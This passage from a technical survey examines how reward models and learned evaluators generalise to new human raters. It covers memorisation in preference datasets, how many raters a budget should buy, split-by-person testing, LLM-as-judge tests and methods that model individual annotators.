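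| Features | PRISM, contribution | PRISM, R² alone | Community Alignment, contribution | Community Alignment, R² alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote each answer | 0.45 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Strength of preference | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
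| User's background | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Verhoeven and colleagues emphasise the ranking by contribution, in which the model that wrote each answer is the strongest determinant of memorisation in PRISM. On its own, however, this feature explains almost none of the variation. It may matter mainly in combination with other features, but its first place clearly depends on the choice of measure. In Community Alignment, the user's background ranks second by both measures.

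All of these are associations. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that establishing causes would require controlled changes inside the reward models.

### Strong preferences

In PRISM, when a pair of answers was in the training data, p rose with the gap between the user's ratings of them. When the pair was held out, the gap hardly mattered, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones.

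Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method, however. Following Meta's *Llama 2*, they required a larger difference in scores for pairs that the user had rated further apart. In the top quarter of pairs, the difference had to be larger by 1 to achieve the same training loss. If a pair in the bottom quarter ended up with a difference of 2, and so a p of 0.88, a pair in the top quarter would need a difference of 3, and so a p of 0.95. (The formula in their appendix adds the margin instead of subtracting it, which would have the opposite effect, but it contains another obvious misprint.)

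This requirement can't explain the similar result for Community Alignment, where it wasn't used. But Community Alignment has no ratings, so the strength of a preference had to be estimated from how often different users chose the same answer to the same prompt. The estimate is therefore closer to a measure of agreement between users than of how strongly any one of them felt. The reward models did worse on pairs where users disagreed more, even after training on those pairs.

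Surprisingly, strong preferences in PRISM were barely easier to predict than weak ones for held-out users. One reason may be that people use the slider differently, so a gap of 30 points could be a strong preference for one user and a mild one for another. Some later evaluators try to correct for this by calibrating to each rater.

### Shortcuts that new users share

The reward models' input didn't identify which of PRISM's 21 language models had written an answer, but the answer's style could provide clues. The reward models' average scores ranked the language models much as users' ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When a user had preferred an answer from a generally less popular language model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they hadn't. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models learned which language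 models people usually like and memorised the exceptions.

Learning this is sensible within PRISM, since the popular models may well have given better answers, but it becomes a problem when a reward model has to judge a language model with a different style. Testing on held-out PRISM users can't reveal the problem, because they rated the same 21 models and mostly liked the same ones.

The reward models similarly predicted that users would prefer the longer or more complex answer, even though Kirk and colleagues had instructed the language models to stay within about 50 words. In PRISM, the average contribution of length and complexity to predicted p was 0.36 for held-out pairs and 0.15 for training pairs. The reward models had apparently memorised many of the cases where a user chose the shorter answer, and otherwise relied on length. They also predicted that users would prefer an answer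 that complied with the request, and had to memorise the cases where a user preferred a refusal.

A second analysis of PRISM supports this. Verhoeven and colleagues trained another network to find recurring differences between the answers, without a predefined list of features, and used GPT-5 to describe them. In the most memorised pairs, the preferred answer was typically brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs on which the reward models' predictions remained uncertain even after training often concerned political controversies, where the choice may depend on the user's views.

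If most people prefer longer answers, length works like a shared artefact, so a disjoint-annotator split can't reveal the problem. A developer could instead test the reward model on pairs of equal length, or on pairs where users chose the shorter answer.

### The second recruitment wave

The clearest sign of something specific to certain users is that, in Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people whose education had ended with secondary school or earlier. This trait contributed about five times as much to the prediction for held-out pairs as any other background detail. The reward models also did somewhat worse on these people's pairs after training on them, but the drop was smaller, so counterfactual memorisation was high.

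Verhoeven and colleagues found no differences in English proficiency or conversation topics, but the group did differ in when its members joined. Zhang and colleagues collected the first wave of data in April and May 2025, then ran a second wave in September and October to recruit more people from under-represented groups. In the part of the dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues used, 13% of users came from the second wave, and almost all of these had at most completed secondary school. Only about 2% of users had that level of education and came from the first wave.

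Education and recruitment wave are therefore almost the same variable here, and the data can't show which one matters. People with less schooling may want different things from a chatbot. But the second wave also took place five months later, and the project could have changed its recruiters, software or task instructions in that time. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the wave as an artefact of how the dataset was built, which is plausible but unproven.

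They also conclude that the reward models memorised this trait, having inferred it from users' prompts and preferences. The experiment's design makes this doubtful. The subset included about 100 second-wave users, and each training set left out only about a fifth of all users, so reward models tested on a held-out second-wave user had usually trained on about 80 others. If the models could identify second-wave users from their text and had learned what such users prefer, they should have done well on the held-out user too. They did badly, which suggests that training on the other second-wave users didn't help much.

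Second-wave users may have chosen more haphazardly. Their pairs would then be hard to predict when held out, and the reward models could only learn each pair individually, which would produce high counterfactual memorisation. Alternatively, these users may have shared a standard that differed from everyone else's, but written prompts that didn't distinguish them from other users. The reward models would then have applied the first wave's standard to them.

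To help decide between these explanations, a researcher could train a reward model only on second-wave users and test it on other users from the same wave. If it predicted their choices better than a model trained on an equal amount of first-wave data, second-wave users would seem to share a standard. If both models did badly, haphazard choices would be more likely.

In PRISM, the user's background mattered much less. Kirk and colleagues collected the data within a single month, so there was no second wave to stand out. PRISM also has far fewer pairs per user, so the reward models had less opportunity to learn about any one person. However, these features cover only recorded traits such as age and religion. If a reward model learned that one user hates bullet points, the analysis would miss it unless that preference correlated with a recorded trait.

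### A larger model, and what to hold out

Verhoeven and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, which has three times as many parameters as the original model. They trained on each pair in eight runs and held it out in two. On PRISM, the results for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more but was hardly better on held-out pairs.

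This makes it less likely that the PRISM results are a quirk of one small model. But both models are small and from the same family, and Verhoeven and colleagues decline to extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters. They also don't report checking the education result in Community Alignment with the larger model.

They recommend that benchmarks for reward models include data far from the training data, for example by holding out certain groups of users or certain response models. This is stricter than the split in their own experiment, which assigned users to training sets at random, so the held-out users came from the same two waves as the training users. A developer who plans to recruit more annotators later would learn more by training on the first wave and testing on the second. For PRISM, the equivalent would be to train on answers from 16 of the language models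 and test on pairs written by the other five.

If accuracy falls on a held-out wave, the developer would still need Geva and colleagues' control to check whether that wave is simply harder to predict. Here, that would mean moving some second-wave users into the training set. The control works only if the reward model can distinguish the waves from the text. Otherwise, the developer would have to add each user's wave to the model's input.

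## How many raters the training and test data need

A developer with a fixed budget can collect many judgements from a few raters or a few judgements from many. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) works out how this choice affects the error in generalising from a sample of judgements to the wider population. Part of that error shrinks with every extra judgement, whoever makes it, but the rest shrinks only with extra raters.

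### Error that more judgements cannot remove

Suppose that m raters each supply n judgements, and that a model's loss on a judgement is a penalty between 0 and 1 for predicting it badly. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. (Barreto and colleagues use a capped version of the logarithmic penalty from the InstructGPT example.) Let W be the variance of the loss among one rater's judgements, averaged over raters, and let B be the variance between raters in their average loss. B is large if the model suits some people much better than others. The average loss over the whole sample then has variance

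$$\frac{W}{mn} + \frac{B}{m}$$

Doubling n halves the part that contains W and leaves the part that contains B unchanged.

To get from this variance to a guarantee, Barreto and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent quantities strays far from its expected value. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, so they apply it to the m raters' average losses instead of the mn judgements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in the sample differs from the average loss in the population by at most

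$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

This bound falls to zero at a rate of 1/√m as m grows, even if each rater judges only one text, but it levels off above zero if only n grows. For a fixed total number of judgements, the bound is therefore smallest when every judgement comes from a different rater.

The bound assumes that the developer draws raters independently from the population that matters and draws each rater's texts independently. It also assumes that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the judgements. This holds for test data but not for training data, because training selects the model that does best on the sample. Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound for training, in which g also contains the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. Their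 general estimate of that number grows exponentially with the number of possible prompts and pairs of answers. For a large language model, the second bound is far too loose to predict the model's actual error, but it shows the same trade-off between raters and judgements.

### Dividing up 5,000 judgements

If a filter is wrong about 30% of judgements on average, and its error rate varies across raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, then B is 0.1², or 0.01. The total variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so W is 0.20. The table shows how precisely 5,000 judgements estimate this filter's loss in the population.

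| Raters | Judgements each | Standard deviation of the estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 357 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.012 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

If the 14 raters judged another million texts, their figure would still be 0.027. Going from 14 raters to 100 achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement. (The bound is more pessimistic, because it has to hold for any distribution of losses. With δ = 0.05, it is 0.20 for 14 raters and 0.024 for 500.)

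Barreto and colleagues concede that it may not always be feasible to have many raters who each judge only a few texts. One reason is that screening and training cost the same however little work a rater goes on to do. Suppose that every candidate makes 20 practice judgements and half of the candidates pass, roughly as in the first exam for Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters. Each accepted rater then costs as much as 40 judgements before starting work. If F is this fixed cost, measured in judgements, the number of judgements per rater that gives the lowest variance for a given budget is

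$$n = \sqrt{F \times \frac{W}{B}} = \sqrt{40 \times 20} \approx 28$$

With a budget worth 5,000 judgements, hiring 73 raters to judge 28 texts each gives a standard deviation of 0.015. Hiring 14 raters with the same money gives 0.028. If each rater judges only one text, the budget pays for just 122 raters and the standard deviation is 0.041, which is worse than with 14. So collecting one judgement per rater is good advice only if recruiting people costs almost nothing.

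Quality control is another obstacle. Suppose that careful raters match a set of reference labels 75% of the time and random clickers match them 50% of the time. If each person judges ten texts and the developer keeps everyone with at least seven matches, the developer rejects 22% of the careful raters and keeps 17% of the random clickers. With 100 judgements each and a cutoff of 63 matches, the developer misclassifies fewer than 1% of either group. A developer who wants to check individual raters therefore needs at least several dozen judgements from each.

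### A reward model that adapts to new raters

More raters make the estimate of an average preference more precise, but an average may still suit individuals badly. Barreto and colleagues therefore also propose a reward model that adapts to each person. It calculates a list of numbers, φ(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y, and person h's reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_h(x, y) = \phi(x, y) \cdot w_h$$

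Everyone shares the features φ, but each person has their own weights w. If a feature measured length, for example, somebody who likes short answers would have a negative weight for it. In practice, the features don't come with names, because the model learns them during training, together with the training raters' weights. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, using a few comparisons by that person.

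In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its share of adverbs. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on the preferences of 60 of these raters and tested it on 500 others. The model predicted 70.5% of the new raters' preferences after ten comparisons from each, 76.6% after 30, and 79.0% after 90. An ordinary reward model that treated everyone alike predicted 62.6%.

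With only five comparisons, however, the adaptive model scored 58.9%, lower than the ordinary model with none. The shared features also had to come from training that distinguished between raters. When Barreto and colleagues refitted the ordinary model's last layer for each new rater, accuracy was 62.9%, barely higher than without refitting.

They also varied the number of training raters from 20 to 100, and accuracy on new raters rose as the number increased. This fits the theory but doesn't test the advice about a fixed budget, because they lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so the number of judgements also rose. The simulated raters were perfectly consistent, unlike people, and their tastes were combinations of features, as the model assumes.

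In a further experiment, slightly closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight for one dataset and ten for another, and held out each in turn. They kept only the examples on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. With 50 comparisons from the held-out rater, the adaptive model matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases. But each reward model had learned an average of many people's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for an individual human.

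### How much a test set is worth

The same variance applies to a test set. Let r be the correlation between two judgements by the same rater, in whatever quantity the developer is averaging, such as whether the filter agreed with the judgement. In the notation above, r = B/(W + B). If N judgements come from raters who made b judgements each, they estimate the average as precisely as this many independent judgements would:

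$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (b - 1)r}$$

In the example of 5,000 judgements, r is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. Even an r this small matters when each rater supplies many judgements, because the formula multiplies r by the number of judgements per rater. The seven new raters in the test of the GPT-3 explanation filter supplied 3,750 judgements, about 536 each. With r = 0.05, these give about as much precision as 135 independent judgements. If the filter agreed with 70% of the raters' judgements, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points, compared with 1.5 points for 3,750 independent judgements.

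However many explanations the same seven people judged, the effective number of judgements could not have exceeded 7/0.05, or 140. With just 100 explanations each, it would have been 118. To reduce the margin of error to 3 points, the developer would need about 50 raters making 100 judgements each.

These figures are only illustrative, and the value of r is assumed. The formula is for a simple average, while Wiegreffe and colleagues' main measure depended on unanimous votes by three raters. It also does not account for several people judging the same explanations, and it assumes that everyone did the same amount of work. Three of the seven did at least 65% of it, so the effective number would be at most about 113.

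In some tasks, r is probably much higher than 0.05. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that some annotators were consistently stricter than others, and that these differences were larger than the differences in quality between the dialogues they rated. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 when the statistical model accounted for raters' behaviour across items.

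A small pool may also miss a kind of rater. If 10% of potential raters have a certain habit, the probability that seven new raters all lack it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The filter could then serve that 10% very badly without the test showing it. Reducing the probability below 5% takes 29 raters.

The average score may not show that a pool includes such a person, as with OpenAI's groups of labelers. To find such people, a developer has to look at each rater's score separately.

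### Splitting by person in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have many measurements from each patient. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group. But if each person contributes ten measurements and the researcher splits them at random into training and test data, a classifier can score 100% by identifying each person from their speed and matching them to their diagnosis in the training data.

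Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect on real data, using classifiers that identified activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs from the phone motion sensor recordings of 30 people. With a random split, the error rate was about 2%, however many people were included. With a split by person, it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. In a simulation, Saeb and colleagues also tested the classifiers on newly generated people, and the split by person estimated the true error much more closely than the random split did.

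They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 split the data by measurement. Studies that did so had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for studies that split by person, although the two groups also worked on different problems. Some researchers still split data by measurement. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review of a small field, describes two studies that pooled everyone's observations and split them at random, and one that left out whole participants.

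A random split probably overstates how well a filter works on new raters much less if the texts are machine-written and randomly assigned to raters, because nothing in the texts then identifies who rated them.

The paper's reviewers did not all accept its advice. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents two reviewers' views and a reply. Max Little objected that people differ so much that removing one person from the training data may remove a pattern the classifier needs. Some of the higher error could then come from the classifier having learned too little, rather than from a more accurate measurement of the same classifier. He added that splitting the data by person doesn't remove other misleading clues. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age and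 still do well on new participants.

Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so its error on new people is what matters. This seems right for a filter that has to satisfy people other than its raters. If the training data leave out a kind of rater, the filter will lack information about such people in use too. But Little's objection does affect the size of the gap, because a filter trained on 11 of 14 raters has learned from a narrower group than the final filter will, so its score on the other three is probably a little too low. His example about age is the same problem as an artefact shared by a whole pool, and it needs a different test.

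### Choosing whom to hold out

The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agreed that the intended use should determine the split, but he argued against leaving out one case at a time because tiny test sets measure error poorly. He recommended holding out 10% to 20% of the data in many different random splits. A developer with 14 raters could hold out three at a time (about 20%), which allows 364 different splits. Repeating the split reduces the influence of any one division, but all the results still come from the same 14 people.

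Leaving out one rater at a time is still useful for finding raters for whom the filter works badly. Varoquaux's objection is weaker when each rater has judged hundreds of texts. With 357 judgements, the standard deviation of one rater's score is only about 2.4 points, so if the filter agreed with the other raters about 72% of the time, a rater with whom it agreed 53% of the time would stand out clearly.

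Rotating which group of raters is held out gives a better estimate of the average gap between familiar and new raters, because much of the variation between raters then cancels out. OpenAI did this with its labelers. Rotation also needs no further labels, but it covers only people whom the developer has already recruited, screened and instructed.

Of these designs, only recruiting new raters to judge the same texts can reach a different kind of person. It also removes differences in text difficulty, but it compares two separate pools of raters, and the peculiarities of both affect the result. With 11 old raters, seven new ones and B = 0.01, the difference between the pools' average agreement with the filter has a standard deviation of almost 5 points, even if everyone judges an unlimited number of texts. A developer who can afford both designs should rotate groups to measure the effect of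 unfamiliarity, and spend the money for new labels on as many new people as possible.

### Error bars that include the raters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times and recalculating the result each time. To include differences between raters, the developer draws raters with replacement and includes all of a rater's judgements each time that rater is drawn. A strict rater might appear twice in one resample and not at all in the next. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on another subject, gives the reason for resampling whole clusters: treating correlated rows as separate data points understates the variance.

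*LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, also resamples annotators, but draws a new sample for every summary. A strict annotator is then over-represented for some summaries and under-represented for others, and these differences largely average out. The resulting error bars reflect disagreement about individual summaries but miss most of the uncertainty that comes from which people the researchers happened to hire.

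Ratings can cluster by conversation or question as well as by rater. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that confidence intervals for average human ratings became at least 10% wider when the intervals accounted for similarities within a conversation. For the explanation filter, the five explanations of each question form a similar cluster, so a full bootstrap would resample questions as well as raters.

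Resampling seven raters also gives error bars that are too narrow. If raters' scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard bootstrap interval from seven raters is about a quarter too narrow. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) advises that the bootstrap works better with about 20 or more observations. Resampling also can't show the effect of rating habits that none of the seven has.

### Testing language-model judges against annotators

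Developers increasingly prompt a general language model to act as the judge instead of training one specially. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether such a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

Calderon and colleagues' test leaves out each annotator in turn. For every item, it compares how well the model and the excluded annotator each agree with the remaining annotators. A t-test over the items then shows whether the model did better than the excluded annotator, after an allowance of 10 to 20 percentage points in the model's favour because it is cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after correcting for multiple tests. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed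 with some form of prompt.

The t-test measures uncertainty about the items but treats the annotators as fixed. A model that would beat only 40% of all potential annotators would still beat at least two of three randomly chosen ones 35% of the time, even with unlimited items. Three annotators are therefore enough to compare a model with those three people, but they are weak evidence about annotators in general.

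For a trained filter, the test also needs annotators who supplied none of the training labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge predicts the annotators' majority vote on every item. A filter that had memorised those votes would therefore get a perfect score. Examples in a prompt can also give a model some information about how the annotators vote. On a dataset of summary ratings by three experts, no model passed without examples in its prompt. With four examples labelled with the experts' majority vote, the share of annotators that GPT-4o-mini beat rose from 0 to 77%. Calderon and colleagues think the examples showed the models how these experts used the rating scale. Other experts may use it differently.

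*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, does not use information about individual annotators. It is meant for datasets in which different people judged different items, often anonymously. The test draws several human judgements of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. It then resamples the items and repeats this many times. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each could use the best of five prompting methods.

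Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough for the test. But because the test doesn't account for who made each judgement, its error bars are the same whether 300 judgements came from three people or 300. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately within each group when the data include each annotator's group.

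## Evaluators that model individual raters, and how they do on new ones

A rater's personal rule may be legitimate, even though a test on new annotators treats it as a source of error. People differ in what they find funny, and *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of words that white annotators may consider harmless and Black or Asian annotators may find offensive. An average of such judgements may suit nobody. Xu and Jurgens add that a majority can outvote the few expert annotators and hide the views of minorities.

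The alternative is to give the evaluator the annotator's identity as an input. It then learns p(y|x,z), the rule of annotator z, instead of an average over annotators. But a new annotator is a z that was not in the training data. Without other information about the person, the evaluator can only use some average of the rules it has learned, much as an ordinary evaluator does.

Modelling raters separately can still help an evaluator predict new raters' verdicts, because the developer can choose how much weight each rater gets. For example, the strict rater who supplied 40% of the labels accepts 10% of explanations that repeat the question. If the other eleven raters accept 80%, an evaluator trained on anonymous labels predicts an acceptance rate of 0.52. An evaluator that predicts each rater's verdict and weights all twelve equally predicts 0.74, much closer to the 0.80 acceptance rate of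 a new pool without the strict rater. Jury learning, one of the methods in Xu and Jurgens's survey, predicts individual votes and lets the developer choose who sits on the jury. But when raters get their texts at random, a developer can make the same correction more easily by giving each rater's labels the same total weight in ordinary training.

### A vector for each rater

Deng and colleagues used eight datasets in which annotators disagree, covering tasks such as recognising emotions, comparing jokes and detecting hate speech. They gave the model two extra inputs about each annotator. The annotator embedding is a list of numbers that the model learns for each person during training. The annotation embedding averages the vectors for the labels that the person gave to other training examples, so someone who mostly answers "very negative" gets one close to the vector for that label. The model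 also learns how much weight to give each embedding for a given text.

For example, four annotators rated the sentiment of a sentence about age discrimination as −1, 0, −2 and −2 on a scale from −2 to 2. A model given only the text predicted −1 for all four. When also given both embeddings, it predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

In the main experiments, the same annotators appeared in the training and test data. In a further experiment, Deng and colleagues trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the other 30%. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base on the five datasets with more than 50 annotators. The "embeddings" columns give the best result from using either embedding or both.

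| Dataset | Annotators | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, embeddings | New annotators, text only | New annotators, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 819 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Emotions | 82 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 1,059 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Inference | 496 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

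The embeddings raised accuracy for known annotators on every dataset, including by 17.5 points on the sentiment dataset. For new annotators, they lowered accuracy on four datasets and made no difference on the fifth. This is expected, because a new annotator's embedding is untrained and there are no earlier labels to average. Deng and colleagues reasonably describe the loss as minimal on four of the datasets, but the accuracy gain seen for known annotators also disappeared entirely.

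The text-only columns show how an ordinary evaluator performs on new annotators. On four datasets, its accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points between known and new annotators. These datasets have between 82 and 1,059 annotators, so no individual's habits could influence the average much, and a pool of a dozen might give a different result. The comparison is also lenient, because the same texts can recur in the training and test data. The 3-point fall on sentiment is harder to interpret, because the test for known annotators used the dataset's original split, which has a much smaller test set.

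Deng and colleagues tried a simpler way to identify annotators, putting each one's code in front of the text, as Geva and colleagues had done with question writers. BERT-base did worse on all five datasets, even for known annotators.

### Learning how each rater uses the scale

An evaluator can also keep one general judgement of a text and learn how each person converts it into a rating. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) asked a language model nine questions about a conversation with an AI system, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations. The model produced a probability for every possible answer to each question, and a small neural network used these probabilities to predict how each human judge would answer. The network has some parameters shared by all judges and others specific to each judge.

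The network predicted judges' overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, with a root-mean-square error of less than 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated language model. (Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily.) The improvement comes from learning both how people in general answer and how each judge does. Only the first helps with a new judge, because the network has no parameters for them until they have rated something.

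*PEBS* uses a much simpler correction and is explicit about what happens with few ratings. It takes the score r that an existing reward model gives an answer, and predicts user j's rating as a straight line:

$$s = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

The offset β is high for a generous user, and the slope α is high for a user who spreads ratings widely. With only a few ratings, a line fitted to one user's data will mostly follow noise. The method therefore moves each user's estimate towards the population average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

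$$\hat\beta_j = \omega_j\,\beta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta^{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets across users, and V is the variance of the error in this user's own estimate. The same formula applies to the slope.

Suppose users' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² is 100, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20 points, so V is 400 divided by the number of ratings. The population offset is 60, and the estimate from one user's ratings alone is 80. After four ratings, V is 100 and ω is 0.5, so the method uses an offset of 70. After 16 ratings, ω is 0.8 and the offset is 76. For a user with no ratings, ω is 0 and the method uses the population offset of 60.

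On PRISM, the population line had an error of 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, which shrinkage reduced by 8.58% to 23.3. All 1,394 people contributed ratings to both their own calibration and the test, so this is a within-user result. When calibration used each person's earlier ratings and the test used their latest, the reduction was 7.55%, so people's use of the scale seems fairly stable over the study. On PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the reduction was 9.66%.

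Fitting each user separately, without shrinkage, already reduced the error on PRISM to 23.7, so most of the improvement came from having the user's own ratings. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, so the method mainly learned how generously a user rates, and very little about which answers that user likes.

This calibration can't learn which of two answers a user prefers, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of the scores. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without shrinkage. A filter that picks the best of five explanations would make the same choices after calibration. A filter with a cutoff might make different ones, because a score that means "acceptable" for a generous rater may not mean that for a strict one.

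The method starts new users on the population line. It did worse than that line at around three ratings per user and needed five to do better. If the variances in the formula were exactly right, shrinkage should on average never do worse than the population line, so some estimate or assumption must fail with so little data. The adaptive reward model of Barreto and colleagues had a similar weakness. Even with all the available data, shrinkage increased the error for 28% of users. The shrinkage paper warns that the method pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which could disadvantage under-represented groups if their members have rated less.

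*PEBS* also reports an experiment on users outside the training data. It relabelled preference pairs with the calibrated scores, trained new language models on them, and found accuracy gains of 8.8 and 12.9 points for two base models. It's not clear why calibration would cause these gains, since it hardly ever changes which of two answers scores higher for the same user. If the relabelling also covered the test pairs, their labels may just have become easier to predict.

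### Groups of raters who agree

Clustering annotators is a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators in 40 datasets covering 18 languages and three tasks: sentiment, emotion and hate speech. For each pair of annotators, they calculated how much the two agreed beyond chance on the texts both had labelled. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped annotators with similar labels. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, eleven annotators formed two groups of three and one of five.

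The model learns to predict each group's majority vote as a separate label. Belay and colleagues report that this classified texts better than either ordinary majority voting or modelling every annotator separately. The best versions used a single network with an output for each group, rather than combining the votes of several networks.

However, they scored the final predictions against the majority label of the whole pool. The results therefore show that group information can help predict the majority label, but not that the model predicts the minority's judgements well. A rater from outside the pool also has no group. To assign one, a developer would need that person to label enough of the texts already labelled by existing annotators to produce meaningful agreement scores. This may take only a few dozen labels, but like the other methods, it needs labels from a new rater before it can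 predict their judgements.

### What a new rater can supply at the start

Demographic details would avoid that problem, since a new rater can give their age or education before judging anything. Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict individuals' ratings and found that adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions. Training on individuals' own annotations, which a new rater doesn't have, helped by a relatively large margin. They used only these four attributes because all their datasets recorded them, and they caution that others might matter.

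Results on PRISM fit this. Of six attributes that *PEBS* examined, only gender was clearly related to how generously people rated, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. Xu and Jurgens conclude from a wider range of studies that the usefulness of demographics depends on the task. For example, group differences appear in judgements of hate speech and toxicity but do not consistently explain disagreement about word similarity. Even where groups differ on average, a group's average may poorly predict how an individual member judges.

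*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that compared many approaches on the same four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. In one of its two tasks, systems had to predict what a particular annotator would answer. The winning system gave a language model as many of the annotator's earlier judgements as possible before it predicted the next one. Its developers found that these examples produced large gains and that annotators' demographics made a negligible difference. Another team, which used the smaller model RoBERTa, got some benefit from nationality and ethnicity.

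Even for annotators seen in training, the gains could be modest. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, a simple rule of always giving the most frequent label was wrong 31.6% of the time, while the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time. No other team did significantly better than the simple rule. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't measure performance on unseen annotators, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. The winning method could in principle handle a new annotator without retraining, but only after that person had supplied some judgements to put in the prompt.

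Raters' own writing may also help predict their judgements. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. About 13,000 commenters gave 212,000 verdicts on 21,000 posts. The model predicted each verdict from the post and the commenter's other comments, which might mention their job, family or opinions. This can work for a commenter whose verdicts are not in the training data. However, some of those other comments contain verdicts on other posts, so the model's input may still include examples of how that person judges.

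With a random split of the verdicts, accuracy was about 85.8%. With new commenters it was about 85.4%, which looks like excellent generalisation. But the new commenters were judging posts that the model had already seen with other people's verdicts. When the posts were new and the commenters familiar, accuracy was only 65% to 71%, depending on which comments the model read. About 70% of all verdicts were that the poster had done nothing wrong, so a model that always gave this answer would have been about as accurate. (The trained model was better at recognising the less common verdict.)

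So the high score for new commenters comes mostly from access to other people's opinions of the same post, which a filter in use would not have.

The forum study did find that the comments helped for familiar commenters. On new posts, accuracy rose from 67.0% without comments to 71.4% with the five most similar to the post. For new commenters, it compared only different types of comment, which gave accuracies between 85.3% and 85.6%, so it doesn't show whether reading any comments helped.

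### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these methods assume that each rater has a stable standard that a model can learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't come from a stable standard. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If so, a model of an individual rater would be fitting judgements that change from one day to the next.

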